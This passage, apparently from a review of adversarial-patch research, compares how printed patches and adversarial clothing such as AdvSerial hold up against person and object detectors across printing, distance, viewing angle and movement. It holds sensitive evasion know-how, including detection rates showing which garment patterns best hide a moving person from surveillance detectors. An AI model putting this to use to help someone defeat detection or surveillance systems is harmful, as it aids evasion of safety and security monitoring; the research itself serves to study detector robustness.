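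Printing changes a patch's colours. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) compared patches on screen with the same patches printed on an industrial printer and photographed. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference in a patch averaged 221 brightness levels out of 255.

They then measured how much this weakened two kinds of compact patch, using five objects photographed from half a metre away. The table gives the detector's average confidence.

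| Detector | No patch | Patch added to the image file | Same patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Most of the effect disappeared even at this short distance. A patch optimised for printing might have kept more of its effect, as the 2026 results below suggest.

Distance is a particular problem for thin lines. Huang, Ren and colleagues filmed with a surveillance camera that records 1,920 pixels across a view 87.6° wide. At a distance of 10 metres, this gives about 100 pixels per metre near the middle of the picture. A 2-centimetre line would be 4 pixels wide at 5 metres, 2 at 10 metres and 0.7 at 30 metres. If the system shrank the picture to 416 pixels across, the resolution at which they trained their pattern, the line would be 0.9 pixels wide at 5 metres and 0.14 at 30 metres.

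A line that fills 14% of a pixel can change the pixel's brightness by at most about 36 levels, even if the line is black on white. The blending would also average out the colour changes along the line, which the attack had optimised pixel by pixel.

Viewing angle makes this worse. Turning a flat surface 60° away from the camera halves the width of a vertical line on it. When a person raises an arm or turns sideways, the midpoint of their box also shifts, but a cross printed on their shirt doesn't move with it. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*, a 2020 paper on printed logos, found that flat patches often become less effective as the viewpoint or posture changes.

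Small movements also change how a thin line falls on the camera's pixel grid, which blends its colour with its surroundings much as resizing does. Physical attacks usually deal with such changes by minimising the average loss over many random transformations $t$:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(A(x,P,t))\big]$$

where $A$ places the patch $P$ in the image $x$ after applying $t$. Bao instead optimised each cross for one image and one known alignment.

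A broad area of colour still covers many pixels after blurring, shrinking or a small shift, while a thin line may not fill even one. This helps explain why Bao credits square and circular patches with "great physical realizability", though Bao gives no reason.

A limit on the number of changed pixels means little when the images come from a camera. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under controlled conditions and found that 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive pictures. Most of those changes may have been tiny, but the $L_0$ norm counts them all, so the camera's noise alone would far exceed the contest's 2% limit.

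However, noise does not always weaken a patch. When Kumar and Agarwal added random extreme pixel values to images with compact patches, the patches' success rate against the classifier ResNet-50 rose from 7.0% to 30.3%. They added the noise digitally, so the experiment did not test a camera.

### Printed patterns in 2026

AdvSerial avoids many of the problems of thin lines because it is smooth and covers most of the body. Huang, Ren and colleagues optimised it over many simulated postures and views, then printed it on clothing and filmed people indoors and outdoors. The table shows how often the detector found people wearing AdvSerial and two earlier garment patterns. The detector found people in ordinary clothes every time.

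| Movement | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 8.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Turning | 21.7% | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| Swinging arms | 61.3% | 52.2% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 53.3% | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| Running | 48.9% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| Sneaking | 16.8% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The team trained AdvSerial against YOLOv5n for this test. In its other comparisons, the team used ready-made versions of earlier patterns, which targeted YOLOv2. If it did the same here, the comparison favours AdvSerial. The results still show that large printed patterns can hide a moving person from a detector, though they are less reliable when arm movements fold or cover them.

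The attack's success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 also depended on viewing direction, dropping almost to zero from a few angles behind the wearer. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR detected people more reliably at close range than at medium or long range. Distance therefore helped this attack against some detectors, probably because the image contained less detail of the person while the pattern still covered most of the body. A thin cross would shrink to less than a pixel under the same conditions.

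Systems that combine several video frames are another obstacle for attackers. Against Sparse4D-v3, which tracks objects in three dimensions over time, AdvSerial had a success rate of 65.8% on driving footage. The detector missed 36.0% of objects even without an attack, so the attack added about 30 percentage points. T-SEA and AdvReal added almost nothing, but AdvTshirt, a much older pattern, reached 64.6%. AdvTshirt's result makes it doubtful that AdvSerial's training for continuous video explains its success. An attacker who edits frames one at a time, as in the contest, cannot be sure that the object will stay hidden from such a system.

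AdvAD, the compact patch that Zhu and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, is closer to Bao's approach because it goes at the centre of each object. They photographed printed patches on vehicles and people and report high success rates, but they show the physical results only as example pictures, without counting how often the patches worked.

None of these studies printed a thin cross or grid and filmed it on an object. Woo and Lee ran the closest physical test, with patches on car roofs and strips beside the cars, but the strips were far wider than Bao's lines and did not cross the cars' centres.
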